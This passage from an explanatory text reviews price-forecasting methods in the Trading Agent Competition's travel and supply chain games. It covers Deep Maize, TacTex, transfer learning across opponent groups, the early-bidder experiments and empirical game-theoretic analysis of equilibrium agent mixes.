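Walverine's fixed forecast is the closest of the seven to the best fixed forecast, but only the sixth closest to the actual means. The two targets are far apart because hotel prices are very uneven. The Shanties cost $68 on average for the first night, but the median was only $9, so a few expensive games pulled up the mean. Average distance gives those games less weight than average squared distance, so forecasts near the typical price score better on it. On average squared distance, sics would have come first among these seven and harami last. So when neither uses flight prices, whether the model beats the averages depends on the type of error an agent needs to avoid.

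### Looking for drift in the fixed forecasts

If relying on old games had biased the averaging agents' forecasts, those forecasts should differ systematically from the actual means. The average room cost $101, and livingagents predicted $102 and PackaTAC $100, so the overall level shows no sign of bias. The agents were less accurate about how prices differed between nights. Both expected the two middle nights to cost at least $80 more than the outer ones, but the actual difference was about $28.

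Either luck or a change in how agents planned trips could have caused this. With such skewed prices, a single room closing at $1,000 adds $17 to the mean of 60 games. Comparing medians would be more reliable, but the study does not report them for the seeding round.

The averages also came from different sets of games. For the second night in the Shanties, UMBCTAC's mean was $133 over 100 games and harami's was $58 over 200. If harami's 200 games had included UMBCTAC's 100, its average would have been at least $66. The gap between their forecasts therefore reflects which games each team used or how it processed them, and we can't read it as a trend in prices.

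SouthamptonTAC's switch near the end of the final is better evidence of change. Under the rule that He and Jennings describe, the agent should forecast non-competitive prices only if all eight of its ten-game price averages are below about $79. Over all 60 games, the four Towers rooms averaged between $109 and $154. If the agent followed its rule, prices must have been much lower by the last eight games. Selection cannot explain a fall during the final. The agents may have changed their bidding, or prices may have been low for ten games by chance.

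cuhk's ten-game average should have responded to such a fall, and cuhk did well for an agent that ignored flight prices. It was the only agent besides Walverine and ATTac (2001) that the best fixed forecast did not significantly beat on EVPP. With no drift, a ten-game average should do slightly worse than a long one. The result is consistent with some benefit from recent data, but the study did not vary the number of games in cuhk's average while keeping the rest of its method the same.

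The gap between ATTac's two versions says little about drift either, because of the probable software fault in the newer one.

Stone and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the training data. They put several price predictors into otherwise identical copies of ATTac. These copies played one another and an agent that placed all its flight and hotel bids at the start. In the first 126 games, the predictors had learned from the 2001 tournament. In the last 622, they learned only from games among the agents in the experiment. The table shows scores relative to the average of all eight agents in the same game.

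| Predictor | Trained on tournament games | Trained on games from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, using the mean forecast | +105 | +166 |
| Boosting, using random samples from the forecast distribution | +28 | +122 |
| Plain average of past prices | −29 | −12 |
| Average for rooms closing at the same time | +9 | −60 |
| Current price, with no training | −34 | −199 |

Both boosting agents gained on the others when their data came from the current agent pool. But the early scores are uncertain by 40 to 50 points, so the improvement from 105 to 166 could be chance. All the trained agents were also changing at the same time, which affected the prices they were trying to predict. In the last phase, the boosted forecast had a root mean square error of $56, against $67 for the plain average and $71 for the average by closing time. Splitting the data by closing time left only an eighth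 as many cases for each forecast, which may be why the average by closing time did worse than the plain average.

### The RoxyBot team's comparison

A later version of RoxyBot, which won the 2006 competition by less than a quarter of a point, also forecast hotel prices from competitive equilibrium. It replaced Walverine's search with a simulated ascending auction (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014, *RoxyBot-06*). All prices start at zero, and in each round the program raises the price of every room that too many clients want. Because demand eventually falls as prices rise, the process always stops, even when no equilibrium exists. If the steps are too large, a price overshoots the equilibrium and stays there, because the program never lowers prices. In the one-auction example, steps of a = 10 would take the price from zero straight to $240, twice the equilibrium.

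Greenwald and colleagues tested this method on the 60 games from 2002. The simulated auctions were about as accurate as Walverine when they used small steps and, like Walverine, expected demand. Greenwald and colleagues stress that they had not tuned their step size, whereas Walverine's settings were highly optimised, but Cheng and colleagues reported that the choice of settings made no detectable difference to how their search converged. Whether or not tuning mattered, a second program reached similar accuracy from the same economic assumption, so Walverine's result does not depend on the details of its search.

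RoxyBot used random groups of 56 clients instead of expected demand. It computed prices for each group, which gave it a distribution of possible prices. The average over 40 groups estimates the average equilibrium price, which Wellman and colleagues had thought might be the better forecast. On the 2002 games, this average did worse than the forecast from expected demand. Greenwald and colleagues suggest that using more than 40 groups might have improved it. They kept the random groups because RoxyBot's bidding method needed a distribution.

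RoxyBot used a model to predict hotel prices, but for entertainment tickets it sampled prices from the last 40 games, because an equilibrium calculation would have taken too long.

Greenwald and colleagues also checked whether the equilibrium assumption remained accurate as the agent pool changed. For the finals of each year from 2002 to 2006, they gave the program the actual preferences of all 64 clients and compared the resulting equilibrium prices with the prices the agents had paid. Because this removes the error from not knowing the clients' preferences, any remaining gap reflects the agents' behaviour or the approximations in the calculation.

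The gap was larger in 2003, perhaps because a new supply chain competition drew teams' attention away from the travel game. It shrank in 2004 and 2005 and grew again in 2006. Greenwald and colleagues could not explain the 2006 increase, except to say that the result depends heavily on the agent pool and that fewer agents entered that year. They still saw a general movement towards equilibrium.

Some of this variation may come from changes in the rules. By 2006 a game lasted nine minutes instead of twelve, the first hotel auction closed after one minute instead of four, and some flights tended to get cheaper. But if changes in the agent pool caused the variation, even a forecaster who uses no past prices can lose accuracy when the opponents change.

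## Forecasters moved to new opponents in a supply chain game

In 2003 TAC added a second game, in which the agents make and sell computers. After each year's tournament, most teams released their agents as programs that anyone could run. Researchers could then train a forecaster on games among one group of agents and test it on games among another. In the comparison of the 2002 hotel forecasts, by contrast, the agents differed in both their methods and their training data.

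### The supply chain game

Six agents run rival computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days, each lasting 15 seconds. They order processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from suppliers, assemble them into 16 types of computer, and sell these to customers. The agent with the highest profit wins.

Each day, customers send about 80 to 320 requests. Each request specifies the type and number of computers, the delivery date, the highest acceptable price and the penalty for late delivery. The agents make sealed offers, and the lowest offer wins the order. Selling prices therefore depend directly on how rivals bid, as well as on customer demand, which follows a random path and can change quickly. Component prices depend on rivals too, because suppliers charge more when the agents' orders take up more of their capacity.

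During a game, an agent never sees its rivals' offers or stocks. It learns which of its own offers won, and the highest and lowest price at which each type of computer sold the day before. Complete logs become available after the game. Forecasts matter because an agent orders components well before it sells the computers made from them, and it can sell its stock today or hold it for a better price.

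About 30 agents entered in 2005 and again in 2006. From the quarter-finals on, they played in groups of six, and the bottom three of each group dropped out each day until six agents remained for a 16-game final. Designers could not change an agent during a round, but it could learn by itself from earlier games in that round.

Profits fell sharply as the weaker agents dropped out. Pardoe and Stone (2007), in *Adapting Price Predictions in TAC SCM*, report that the six finalists of 2005 each averaged between $8.8 million and $14.9 million a game in the seeding round. In the final, three of them lost money, and the winner's average fell from $14.9 million to $4.7 million. Using each finalist's seeding average as the forecast for the final would have overestimated its profit by $8 million to $11 million a game.

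### Deep Maize's forecaster

Deep Maize is the supply chain agent of Wellman's group at Michigan. Like Walverine, the 2003 version started from theory, with an idealized equilibrium analysis of the game that Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, in *Distributed Feedback Control for Decision Making on Supply Chains*, describe. By 2005 the group had turned to past games. Kiekintveld, Miller and colleagues, in *Forecasting Market Prices in a Supply Chain Game*, explain the new method, which predicts selling prices as follows:

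1. Describe the current market by a few numbers. For forecasts of later days, these are the recent high prices, the estimated level and trend of customer demand, the day of the game, and the trend in prices over the last ten days.
2. Search the past games for the situations that differ least from the current one, taking no more than one from each game. The program measures each difference in standard deviations, so that it can add differences in prices to differences in demand. It rejects a situation that differs too much in any single respect.
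3. Look up what happened next. For a 20-day forecast, average the prices that followed 20 days later in those games.

The program can average either the later prices in similar games or the changes in price. Suppose a computer now sells for $1,800, and in three similar games it sold for $1,600, $1,650 and $1,700 before each price fell by $100 over 20 days. The average of the later prices is $1,550, but subtracting the average drop from today's price gives $1,700. If tougher rivals had kept prices low throughout the old games, the forecast based on changes would be better, because it depends only on prices moving the same way against the new opponents.

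Deep Maize searched two sets of games. One contained 95 tournament games, chosen because all the agents had played competitively and none had obviously failed. The other contained 45 games that Deep Maize had played against copies of itself. After each of these games, the designers added its data to the set the copies used for their next forecasts. They hoped the sequence would approach a competitive equilibrium and so resemble a final among six strong agents, a line-up that is rare in earlier rounds. The procedure is similar to Osepayshvili and colleagues' search for self-confirming prices.

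The last step adjusts the forecast to the current opponents. For any offer that Deep Maize might make, each set of games gives a probability that the offer will win. The agent combines the two probabilities by the formula

a(b·P_tournament + (1 − b)·P_self-play) + c

where b sets the weight of the tournament games, and a and c correct errors that both forecasts share. Every so often the agent tries many values of the three constants and keeps those that would have best predicted which of its own recent offers won.

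For example, if the tournament games give an offer a 70 percent chance and the self-play games give it 40 percent, b = 0.8 makes the combined forecast 64 percent. If only half of such offers have been winning lately, a = 0.75 and c = 0.02 lower the forecast to 50 percent. The agent scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the result. When half the offers win, a forecast of 64 percent averages −0.73 and one of 50 percent averages −0.69, so the search ranks 50 percent higher. The offer results used for scoring all come from the current game, so they reflect the opponents Deep Maize is facing.

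### What the forecasts were worth

Kiekintveld and his co-authors tested the method in six-agent games with two copies each of Deep Maize and the 2005 finalists MinneTAC and TacTex. One copy of Deep Maize always used price changes and the online correction, while the other used a different forecast in each of four sets of at least 35 games.

| Forecast used by the other copy | Difference in score per game |
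|---|---|
| Price changes, no correction | −$2.3 million |
| Prices themselves, with correction | +$0.3 million |
| Prices themselves, no correction | −$1.2 million |
| Baseline without past games | −$9.1 million |

The baseline assumed that prices would stay within the range of the last five days, apart from an adjustment for expected demand. This is a reasonable forecast for tomorrow, since today's average price explains about 99 percent of the variation in the next day's. But the agent that used it earned $9.1 million less per game than its twin, a bigger gap than the $6.7 million between first and last place in the 2005 final. Leaving out only the correction cost $2.3 million, so most of the loss came from ignoring past games.

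Old games from other line-ups were therefore very valuable, at least against these four opponents. Kiekintveld and colleagues call this line-up convenient but ad hoc, and the size of the benefit might differ against others. The benefit also depended on how the agent used its forecasts. The two versions that predicted prices themselves had larger average errors over the next 50 days than the baseline, yet they scored about $8 million and $9 million more. Their errors were mostly at extreme prices, where Deep Maize rarely bid.

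The self-play games were much less useful. When Kiekintveld and his co-authors tested the forecasts on the 2005 final, those based on the tournament games alone were almost exactly as accurate as those based on both sets, and those based on the self-play games alone were almost always worse. They concluded that their procedure had not produced a useful approximation of the final, and that the online correction had given the bad forecasts little weight. The self-play set was less than half as large as the tournament set, which may account for part of the difference. But self-confirming predictions also assume that the agents share a strategy, and the other five finalists had not adopted Deep Maize's strategy.

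Looking instead for old games with the same opponents is difficult because, in this game too, an agent's name "is not a reliable indicator of an identical strategy", as Kiekintveld and his co-authors warn. Choosing only games with very similar strategies also leaves fewer games to learn from. Deep Maize's search doesn't depend on names because it compares market conditions.

### Training on one group and testing on another

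David Pardoe and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, designed TacTex, which won the supply chain competition in 2005 and 2006. Stone had also led the work on ATTac. Pardoe and Stone too modeled the market rather than individual opponents, partly because an agent can behave differently depending on which other agents are playing. They suggested that games with different agents but similar conditions might be a better guide than games with the same agents under different conditions.

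To test how well such a model works against new opponents, Pardoe and Stone formed four groups of six agents and ran 50 games with each group. The model predicts how much the average price of each type of computer will change in ten days. It uses 31 facts that an agent can observe or estimate during a game, such as recent prices and customer demand. For each group, they trained one model on that group's games and another on the games of the other three groups combined. The table gives the errors as fractions of a computer's base price, a reference price that depends on its components. For a computer with a base price of $2,000, an error of 0.06 is $120.

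| Model | Tested on group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on group 1 | 0.0606 | 0.0740 | 0.0657 | 0.0647 |
| Trained on group 2 | 0.0636 | 0.0711 | 0.0676 | 0.0656 |
| Trained on group 3 | 0.0641 | 0.0763 | 0.0615 | 0.0634 |
| Trained on group 4 | 0.0640 | 0.0766 | 0.0637 | 0.0597 |
| Trained on the three other groups | 0.0620 | 0.0743 | 0.0641 | 0.0632 |
| Extending the last ten days' trend | 0.1173 | 0.1220 | 0.1074 | 0.1107 |

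Every group's own model was the most accurate, by small but statistically significant margins. A model from a single other group had 4 to 10 percent more error, and a model from the other three groups combined had 2 to 6 percent more. Ignoring past games and extending the current trend nearly doubled the error.

The groups shared some agents. TacTex played in all of them, because its designers only needed forecasts for games in which it took part. Group 4 consisted entirely of strong agents that also played in other groups. The combined model for group 4 had therefore learned from games with each of that group's agents, but never with all six together. This new combination of known agents was enough to make its forecasts 6 percent worse.

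In *Adaptive Trading Agent Strategies Using Market Experience*, Pardoe (2011) repeated the test with nine groups and added forecasts of component prices. Some of the groups were much more unusual, including one with five simple agents written by students and three with four copies of a single agent. When a model trained on one group was tested on another, its error was typically about 10 percent higher for computers, and about 20 percent higher for components, than the error of a model trained on the group being tested. The increases ranged from 3 to 29 percent for computers and from 2 to 101 percent for components. The largest occurred when a model of component prices trained on the students' group was tested on a group of tournament agents.

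One of the nine groups was the actual final of 2010, which gives the closest thing to a realistic test:

| Training games | Error for computers in the 2010 final | Error for components in the 2010 final |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 final itself, leaving out the game tested | 0.0580 | 0.0523 |
| Four copies of the 2009 winner and two of TacTex | 0.0635 | 0.0558 |
| Strong agents from 2005 and 2006 | 0.0642 | 0.0578 |
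| Five agents from 2005 and one from 2006 | 0.0627 | 0.0706 |
| Six copies of the 2010 TacTex | 0.0750 | 0.0629 |
| Five students' agents and TacTex | 0.0681 | 0.0970 |

Newer training data did not reliably give better forecasts. Of the outside groups, the one with five agents from 2005 yielded the best forecasts of computer prices five years later. The same group's model for component prices was 35 percent less accurate than the model trained on the final itself. The six copies of TacTex were up to date, but training on their games gave the worst forecasts of computer prices. As with Deep Maize's self-play, games among copies of one's own agent were a poor substitute for games among different agents.

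Models of single opponents can carry over much less well than models of a market. In TAC's advertising game, eight agents bid for places beside search engine results. Pardoe trained models to estimate the probability that a particular agent would bid more than a given amount, then applied the model of one agent, MetroClick, to the bids of a very different one, Schlemazl. The model's root-mean-square error was 0.585, worse than the 0.5 that would result from estimating 50 percent for every bid.

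The differences in accuracy affected profits. When one copy of TacTex switched from a general model of computer prices to one trained on its current opponents, it gained $0.80 million a game against other copies of TacTex and $0.99 million in the group with four copies of Deep Maize. The same switch for component prices gained $0.26 million in one group and nothing in the other. In another experiment by Pardoe and Stone, a version of TacTex that predicted no changes in computer prices scored $4.27 million less than the normal version. The opponents differed between these experiments, so the comparison is rough, but a model trained on agents other than its current opponents seems to have given TacTex most of the benefit of forecasting.

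### Forecasting games with hidden opponents

In these experiments, the designers of TacTex chose both the groups and the model. In 2007 they also organised a side competition, the Prediction Challenge, which tested several teams' forecasters without telling the teams who the opponents were until afterwards (Pardoe and Stone, 2008, *The 2007 TAC SCM Prediction Challenge*). The organisers drew three groups of five agents at random from the released programs and had each group play 16 games against the organisers' own simple agent. They then replayed the games day by day, giving each forecaster exactly the messages that the simple agent had received. The forecasters predicted current prices and prices 20 days ahead.

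Replaying completed games ensured that all forecasters faced the same situations and could not affect the prices. In a live game, an agent might try to manipulate prices to make its earlier predictions come true.

| Forecaster | Computers, current | Computers, 20 days ahead | Components, current | Components, 20 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Maize | 0.0468 | 0.0959 | 0.0392 | 0.0943 |
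| TacTex | 0.0455 | 0.0916 | 0.0428 | 0.1034 |
| Botticelli | 0.0471 | 0.1024 | 0.0417 | 0.0970 |
| Kshitij | 0.0487 | 0.1109 | 0.1333 | 0.1389 |

Deep Maize won on average rank. One might have expected each forecaster to do best on the opponents most similar to those in its training data, so that the ranking would differ between the three groups. In general it did not. But the choice of training data may still have influenced the overall result. Pardoe points out that in 2008 the three participants' errors for future component prices were within 0.0032 of one another, while training a model on a different group typically changed its error by more than 0.01. (The comparison is inexact, because the models predicted changes over different periods.)

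Single opponents caused some large errors. On day 201 of the games in one group, the 2005 version of MinneTAC asked suppliers for large quantities of components and then declined their offers, presumably to raise prices for its rivals. Errors in predictions of current component prices jumped. TacTex and Botticelli returned to their usual accuracy within two days and Deep Maize within three, because new prices soon replaced the misleading ones. The 20-day forecasts made on day 181 were also wrong, and the forecasters could not have predicted the change from anything in the market that day.

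Recent prices from the current game help a forecaster cope well with unfamiliar opponents when it is predicting same-day prices. In *Learning to Predict Prices in a Supply Chain Management Game* (2007), Chen, Greenwald and Bascetincelik compared several methods they had used in the challenge and found that simple heuristics worked very well, especially for current prices. At the start of a game there are no recent prices, so the only data come from old games. In 2007 TacTex's predictions had large errors on the first and last days. For 2008 its designers had it use average prices from its training games as its predictions for those days, and this was enough for it to win.

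### How many new games it takes

Pardoe distinguishes four ways in which an agent can adapt to a new market, meaning a new group of opponents in these games:

- It can learn only from games against the new opponents.
- It can use those games to work out which known group the opponents most resemble, and rely on what it knows about that group.
- It can learn only from the new games, but with a learning method whose settings it has tuned on old ones.
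- It can learn from old and new games together, by combining either the data or the models trained on them.

He expected that with enough new games, learning from those games alone would do at least as well as any other method. A tournament round may be too short for that. In the 2006 final, Pardoe and Stone compared a fixed model, trained on simulated games among groups 1 to 3, with models trained only on the final. The fixed model was at least as good until about eight games were available, and somewhat worse after that. In another experiment, a model needed about 30 games to reach its best accuracy, almost twice as many as the final had.

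Pardoe got similar results when he tried new groups made up of copies of TacTex or Deep Maize. For three of four kinds of forecast, the model trained on new games caught up with the best model from another group after about eight games. For the fourth, component prices in the Deep Maize group, it had still not caught up after 16. A quarter-final lasted only eight games, so an agent would have had enough new data only when the round was over. It would also have needed the complete logs, and from 2007, the organisers no longer released those during a round.

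An agent can still use new data before it has eight new games, and old data afterwards. Pardoe and Stone also trained a model on the new games plus a small sample of cases from 150 old ones. To choose the sample size, they left out each new game in turn and checked which mixture best predicted it. With two new games, the best choice was 5 percent of the old data, equivalent to seven and a half games, which made up nearly 80 percent of the training cases. With 15 new games, it was 1 percent, or one and a half games, which made up less than 10 percent of the training cases.

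Once six new games were available, this mixture was more accurate than either the fixed model or a model trained only on new games. A weighted average of the old and new models was even more accurate. With four or fewer new games, neither method clearly improved on the fixed model. Four of TacTex's five opponents in the final also appeared in the simulated games, so the old data may have been more useful than data from entirely different agents would be.

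### Weighting each old case separately

Taking a random sample of the old data reduces the weight of all old situations equally, though some may be much more relevant to the new opponents than others. Pardoe developed a method called two-stage TrAdaBoost.R2 that weights each old case separately. It extends boosting, the technique that ATTac used, to combine data from different sources:

1. Pool the old and new cases and give them equal weights.
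2. Train a model on the pool and measure its error on each old case. Multiply the weight of that case by β^e, where e is its error divided by the largest error, and β is a number below 1.
3. Repeat this step, each time choosing β so that the new cases' share of the total weight rises by a fixed amount, until the old cases have no weight left.
4. After each repetition, freeze the weights of the old cases and build a boosted model. Estimate its accuracy on new cases left out of the training.
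5. Use the model with the smallest estimated error.

With β = 0.5, an old case with an error of 0.1 keeps 93 percent of its weight relative to a new case, and one with an error of 0.8 keeps 57 percent. After five repetitions with the same errors and β, they keep 71 percent and 6 percent. Unlike ordinary importance weighting, Pardoe's method estimates relevance from the outcomes of new games. It therefore needs no information about who was playing, but it cannot start until some new games have been played.

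The method worked even when the old games were very different from the new ones. Pardoe used it to forecast component prices in a group of tournament agents, with old data from the students' group. A model trained on the old data alone had twice the error of the tournament group's own model, but the method produced a very accurate model with only 50 new cases. For some amounts of new data, the least similar group helped more than a moderately similar one. Pardoe suggests that the dissimilar games may have contained a few highly relevant situations, which the method found. Adding more groups of old games never made the forecasts notably worse.

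He also tried it on the travel game, using data from the 2004 and 2005 finals to help forecast hotel prices in the 2006 final. By then, some agents had been replaced and others had improved a great deal. Adding the older data still made the forecasts significantly more accurate than learning from the 2006 games alone, for every amount of 2006 data he tried.

These tests made the task easier than it would be in a tournament. Pardoe drew the new cases at random from a set of games, so even 50 cases could cover many different games. In a tournament, the first 500 cases might all come from one game in which customer demand happened to be high. When he repeated the supply chain experiments with complete games, the method still improved on using new games alone. For computer prices, it worked better when he estimated accuracy on whole games left out of training. The prices of different computers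 tend to rise and fall together, so a model can look more accurate than it is when tested on other cases from a game it was trained on.

He then measured the effect on profits in games among copies of TacTex. The table compares an agent that used the general models with agents that learned from a few new games.

| New games available | New games only | Old and new games, two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
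| 4 | −$0.29 million | +$0.23 million |
| 8 | +$0.14 million | +$0.36 million |

The differences have the expected signs, but none is statistically significant. An agent that learned only from 30 new games gained $1.12 million.

When the old and new cases came from the same group, the method's forecasts were less accurate than those of a model trained on the old cases alone. This was partly because Pardoe limited the method to 2,000 old cases to save time, but for supply chain prices it was still less accurate when he used all of them. He therefore recommends checking whether the old and new data differ before using the method.

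### Opponents that keep changing

In most of Pardoe's experiments, the opponents changed once and then stayed the same, but in one test they changed gradually. Six copies of TacTex played 30 games while he altered three of their settings a little at a time. The copies became more inclined to hoard or sell off computers in anticipation of price changes, placed more short-term orders for components, and cut some of their large early orders to a third of the original size. He then fixed the settings and ran another 30 games to test the forecasts.

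Pardoe tried training windows from the last 4 games to the last 28. For each window, he compared a model trained on those games alone with one that also used the earlier games as old data, weighted by the two-stage method. Adding the earlier games reduced the error for every window, for both computers and components. It also made the choice of window less important, since a forecaster who chose too short a window could still use helpful cases from earlier games.

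Pardoe had expected data from earlier games to stay useful in such a market, because an agent whose opponents keep changing never has much data on their current behaviour. The result fits this expectation, but it comes from a single run of 30 games, so he could not test its statistical significance. The gains were also small. All the errors for computer prices were between 0.109 and 0.115, with or without the earlier games.

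The change in this test followed a schedule unrelated to the forecasts. The released programs could not react to results, as designers and learning agents do in a real tournament. Pardoe and Stone said it was unclear how their methods would work if other agents were adapting too. They also set aside the possibility that TacTex, by acting on its forecasts, might move prices enough to make those forecasts wrong.

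The games among six copies of TacTex suggest that this could matter. All six built up or sold off stocks in anticipation of price changes, and their computer prices were the hardest to predict of the nine groups. Even a model trained on that group had an error of 0.092, compared with 0.058 for the 2010 final. These copies used fixed models. If they had retrained after every game, each would have learned from prices that the others' previous models had helped to set.

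## Replayed games with chosen mixes of agents

Stone and colleagues had already let agents retrain on prices the agents helped set, in their travel-game experiment with seven copies of ATTac that differed only in how they predicted hotel prices. The eighth agent in every game was an "early bidder". It worked out the best trips using average hotel prices from past games, then placed all its flight and hotel bids as soon as the first flight prices appeared. It offered $1,001 for every room it needed and never changed a bid.

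The agents first played 126 games with predictors trained on the 2001 tournament. In the next phase, of 157 games, they began retraining every six hours, at first on data from both the tournament and the experiment's own games. They then played 622 games with predictors trained only on the experiment's own games. The table shows each agent's rank and its score relative to the average of all eight agents.

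| Agent | Tournament data | Both kinds of data | Data from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early bidder | +140 (1st) | +153 (1st) | +117 (3rd) |
| Boosting, using the mean forecast | +105 (2nd) | +132 (2nd) | +166 (1st) |
| Boosting, using random samples | +28 (3rd) | +86 (3rd) | +122 (2nd) |
| Current price, with no training | −34 (6th) | −157 (8th) | −199 (8th) |

The early bidder led for 283 games and then fell to third. Its score dropped by only 23 points between the first phase and the last, which could be chance. Over the same period, it went from 35 points ahead of the better boosting agent to 49 behind. If the errors in these scores are independent, that 84-point swing has a standard error of about 69, so it is weak evidence at best that retraining overturned the ranking.

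### When other agents copy a good strategy

Changing the mix of agents had a far larger effect than changing their data. Stone and his colleagues ran 197 games with one early bidder and seven copies of ATTac, and 27 games with seven early bidders and one ATTac. All the agents used what they had learned from the 2001 tournament, without retraining. In the table, spending is the clients' utility minus the agent's score.

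| Line-up | Agent | Score | Clients' utility | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One early bidder, seven ATTacs | Early bidder | 2,869 | 10,079 | 7,210 |
| One early bidder, seven ATTacs | Best version of ATTac | 2,614 | 9,671 | 7,057 |
| Seven early bidders, one ATTac | Early bidder | −4,880 | 9,870 | 14,750 |
| Seven early bidders, one ATTac | ATTac | 2,431 | 8,909 | 6,478 |

A lone early bidder beat all three versions of ATTac that it played against. Its clients got better trips for almost the same money, because it had a use for every flight and room it bought. When seven agents bid this way, their clients' trips were nearly as good, but the agents paid twice as much.

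The jump occurs because every winner pays the 16th-highest bid. A single early bidder has eight clients and can place at most eight bids for a given hotel night, so other agents' more moderate bids set the price. Seven early bidders have 56 clients. Six of the ten possible pairs of travel dates include the second night, so about 34 of those clients would like a room then. However they divide between the two hotels, at least one hotel gets 16 or more bids of $1,001, and everyone who stays there pays $1,001. The early bidders also see the same flight prices and use the same hotel averages, which tends to send them into the same auctions.

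A designer who had data only from the games with one early bidder would have had good reason to copy it. Copying would have been a sound choice for the first team to try it, but ruinous if every team had done the same. Stone and his colleagues did not run the mixes in between, so their results do not show how many copies it takes for the advantage to disappear. They suspected that the early bidder might lose its advantage over seven ATTacs if the ATTacs could retrain.

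### The story of livingagents

The early bidder imitates livingagents, an entry by the German company living systems AG that won the 2001 competition. *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Successful TAC Participation* (Fritschi and Dorer, 2002) describes its method. For each client, livingagents compared all 20 possible trips (ten pairs of dates, two hotels) at the current flight prices and the average hotel prices of earlier rounds. It bought the flights at once, bid high for the rooms, and ignored hotel prices for the rest of the game.

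Those averages were out of date by the final. Fritschi and Dorer compared 759 games of the seeding round with the 24 games of the final and found that all eight hotel prices had fallen, with five of the drops statistically significant. The average room price fell from $95 to $64, and the third night in the Towers fell the most, from $174 to $86. The rules and the distribution of clients had not changed, so this is unusually direct evidence that a new agent pool can make old prices misleading.

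The agent won anyway because overestimating prices did not raise what it paid. It would have bid high for its rooms whatever price it expected, so the error could only make it choose the wrong trips. For example, a client might want to stay in the Towers for the third night but be able to leave a day early for a penalty of 100. The client should leave early at the old average price of $174, but at the new average of $86, leaving early scores 14 points less than staying.

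Lower prices also helped livingagents directly. It averaged 3,012 points in the seeding round, where technical failures left it with a score of zero in 17 of its 305 games. If 3,012 is a plain average, it would have been about 3,190 without those games. In the final, livingagents averaged 3,670, about 480 points above that adjusted figure. An agent needs about 16 rooms a game, so paying $31 less per room would save it about $500, which is roughly the same as the difference.

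In their account of the competition, Wellman and colleagues attribute the low prices to livingagents' opponents, most of which watched the hotel auctions and avoided rooms that were becoming expensive. This kept prices low and steady for everyone. When prices are steady, an agent gains little by waiting for information, and waiting means paying higher air fares. Stone and his co-authors call livingagents' strategy a parasite. They compare it with the winner of an earlier double-auction tournament in Santa Fe, which let other agents find a stable price and then bid at the last minute.

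Fritschi and Dorer similarly concluded that a simple strategy can beat more sophisticated ones even if it is vulnerable to other simple strategies, against which the sophisticated ones do better. The organisers expected some natural balance between agents that adapt and agents that commit early, and left it to later research to find that balance.

### Building an empirical game

To find such a balance, a researcher needs scores for many mixes of agents, including mixes that no tournament has produced. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, these scores come from simulation. The researcher chooses a set of strategies, runs games with different combinations of them, and records the average payoffs in a table called the empirical game, which can then be analyzed with the usual tools of game theory. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the approach to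 work on auctions and supply chains around 2001 and says the trading competitions drove much of its development.

In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) studied a game in which six agents make and sell computers, using six of the programs that teams had released after the 2005 tournament. A program can fill more than one seat, and the order of seats doesn't matter, so there are 462 possible line-ups. Each line-up needs many games because prices and profits vary a great deal. A single game occupied seven processors for an hour.

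They reduced the work by treating the six players as three pairs, with both members of a pair using the same program, which left 56 line-ups. After discarding games in which an agent had lost contact with the server for six days or more, they had 2,110 games, at least 28 for each line-up. They also adjusted profits for customer demand, because a program that happened to play in games with many customers would otherwise look better than it was.

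For each line-up, they then asked which pair could gain most by switching to another program. If no pair can gain by switching, the line-up is a Nash equilibrium. In the 2005 game, at least one pair could gain by switching in each of the 56 line-ups. Following the best switch from one line-up to the next always led to the same cycle of three line-ups, so teams that kept changing programs in this way would never settle on one. A forecaster who assumed that the latest line-up would last would be wrong after every switch.

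However, the smallest of these gains was only $0.04 million a game, which could easily be chance, so one of the line-ups may be stable after all. Wellman and his co-authors illustrate this problem in their survey with 100 randomly generated auction games. When they simulated each strategy profile 100 times, many profiles that looked like approximate equilibria were not. These false equilibria gradually disappeared as they increased the number of simulations per profile to 1,000.

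### The equilibrium mix

Even if no fixed line-up is stable, a mixture can be. In a mixed equilibrium, each player draws its program at random with certain probabilities, and no player can gain by choosing differently. Jordan and colleagues looked for one with replicator dynamics, a rule much like the one that Axelrod used for his simulated generations. The search starts with equal shares of all the programs and repeats the step

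new share = old share × [1 + α × (program's payoff − average payoff)]

where α sets the speed. The payoffs are averages over opponents drawn from the current mix, so the program recalculates them after every step. Suppose two programs have equal shares and earn $3 million and $1 million. With α = 0.1 and payoffs in millions, their shares become 55 and 45 percent.

The shares stop changing when every program still in use earns the same. The resulting mix may not be an equilibrium, because a program whose share has reached zero cannot return, even if it would now earn more than the others. Researchers therefore check whether any agent in the final mix could earn more by switching to another program. The mix that Jordan and colleagues found passed this test.

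| Program, 2005 | Result in the 2005 tournament | Share of the equilibrium mix |
|---|---|---|
| PhantAgent | eliminated in the semifinals | 40.0% |
| Mertacor | third | 37.6% |
| TacTex | first | 11.2% |
| MinneTAC | fifth | 5.7% |
| Deep Maize | fourth | 5.5% |
| GoBlueOval | eliminated in the quarter-finals | 0% |

PhantAgent has the largest share, even though it lost an average of $6.64 million a game in its semifinal. It coped best with playing against copies of itself. The other programs did badly in line-ups with many of their own copies, perhaps because the copies bought components on the same days and acted on the same predictions. Switching to Mertacor was the most profitable change in 30 of the 35 line-ups without it.

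The use of pairs may have influenced these results. Every line-up contains at least two copies of each program it includes, whereas each team entered only one agent in the tournament. Jordan and his co-authors acknowledge that designers may not have cared how their agents did against copies. A switch in the reduced game also changes two agents at once, so a strategy that works when one agent uses it but not when two do, as the early bidder's might, would look worse than it is. Later methods of reducing a game avoid this by letting one agent switch alone and grouping only its opponents.

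The mix also depends on which programs are in the table. When Jordan and colleagues left Mertacor out of the search, a player could gain $3.5 million by switching from the resulting mix, presumably to Mertacor. When they left out MinneTAC or Deep Maize, the possible gains were below $0.5 million. Two of the six 2005 finalists were missing from the table because their teams had not released them.

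### Agents from different years

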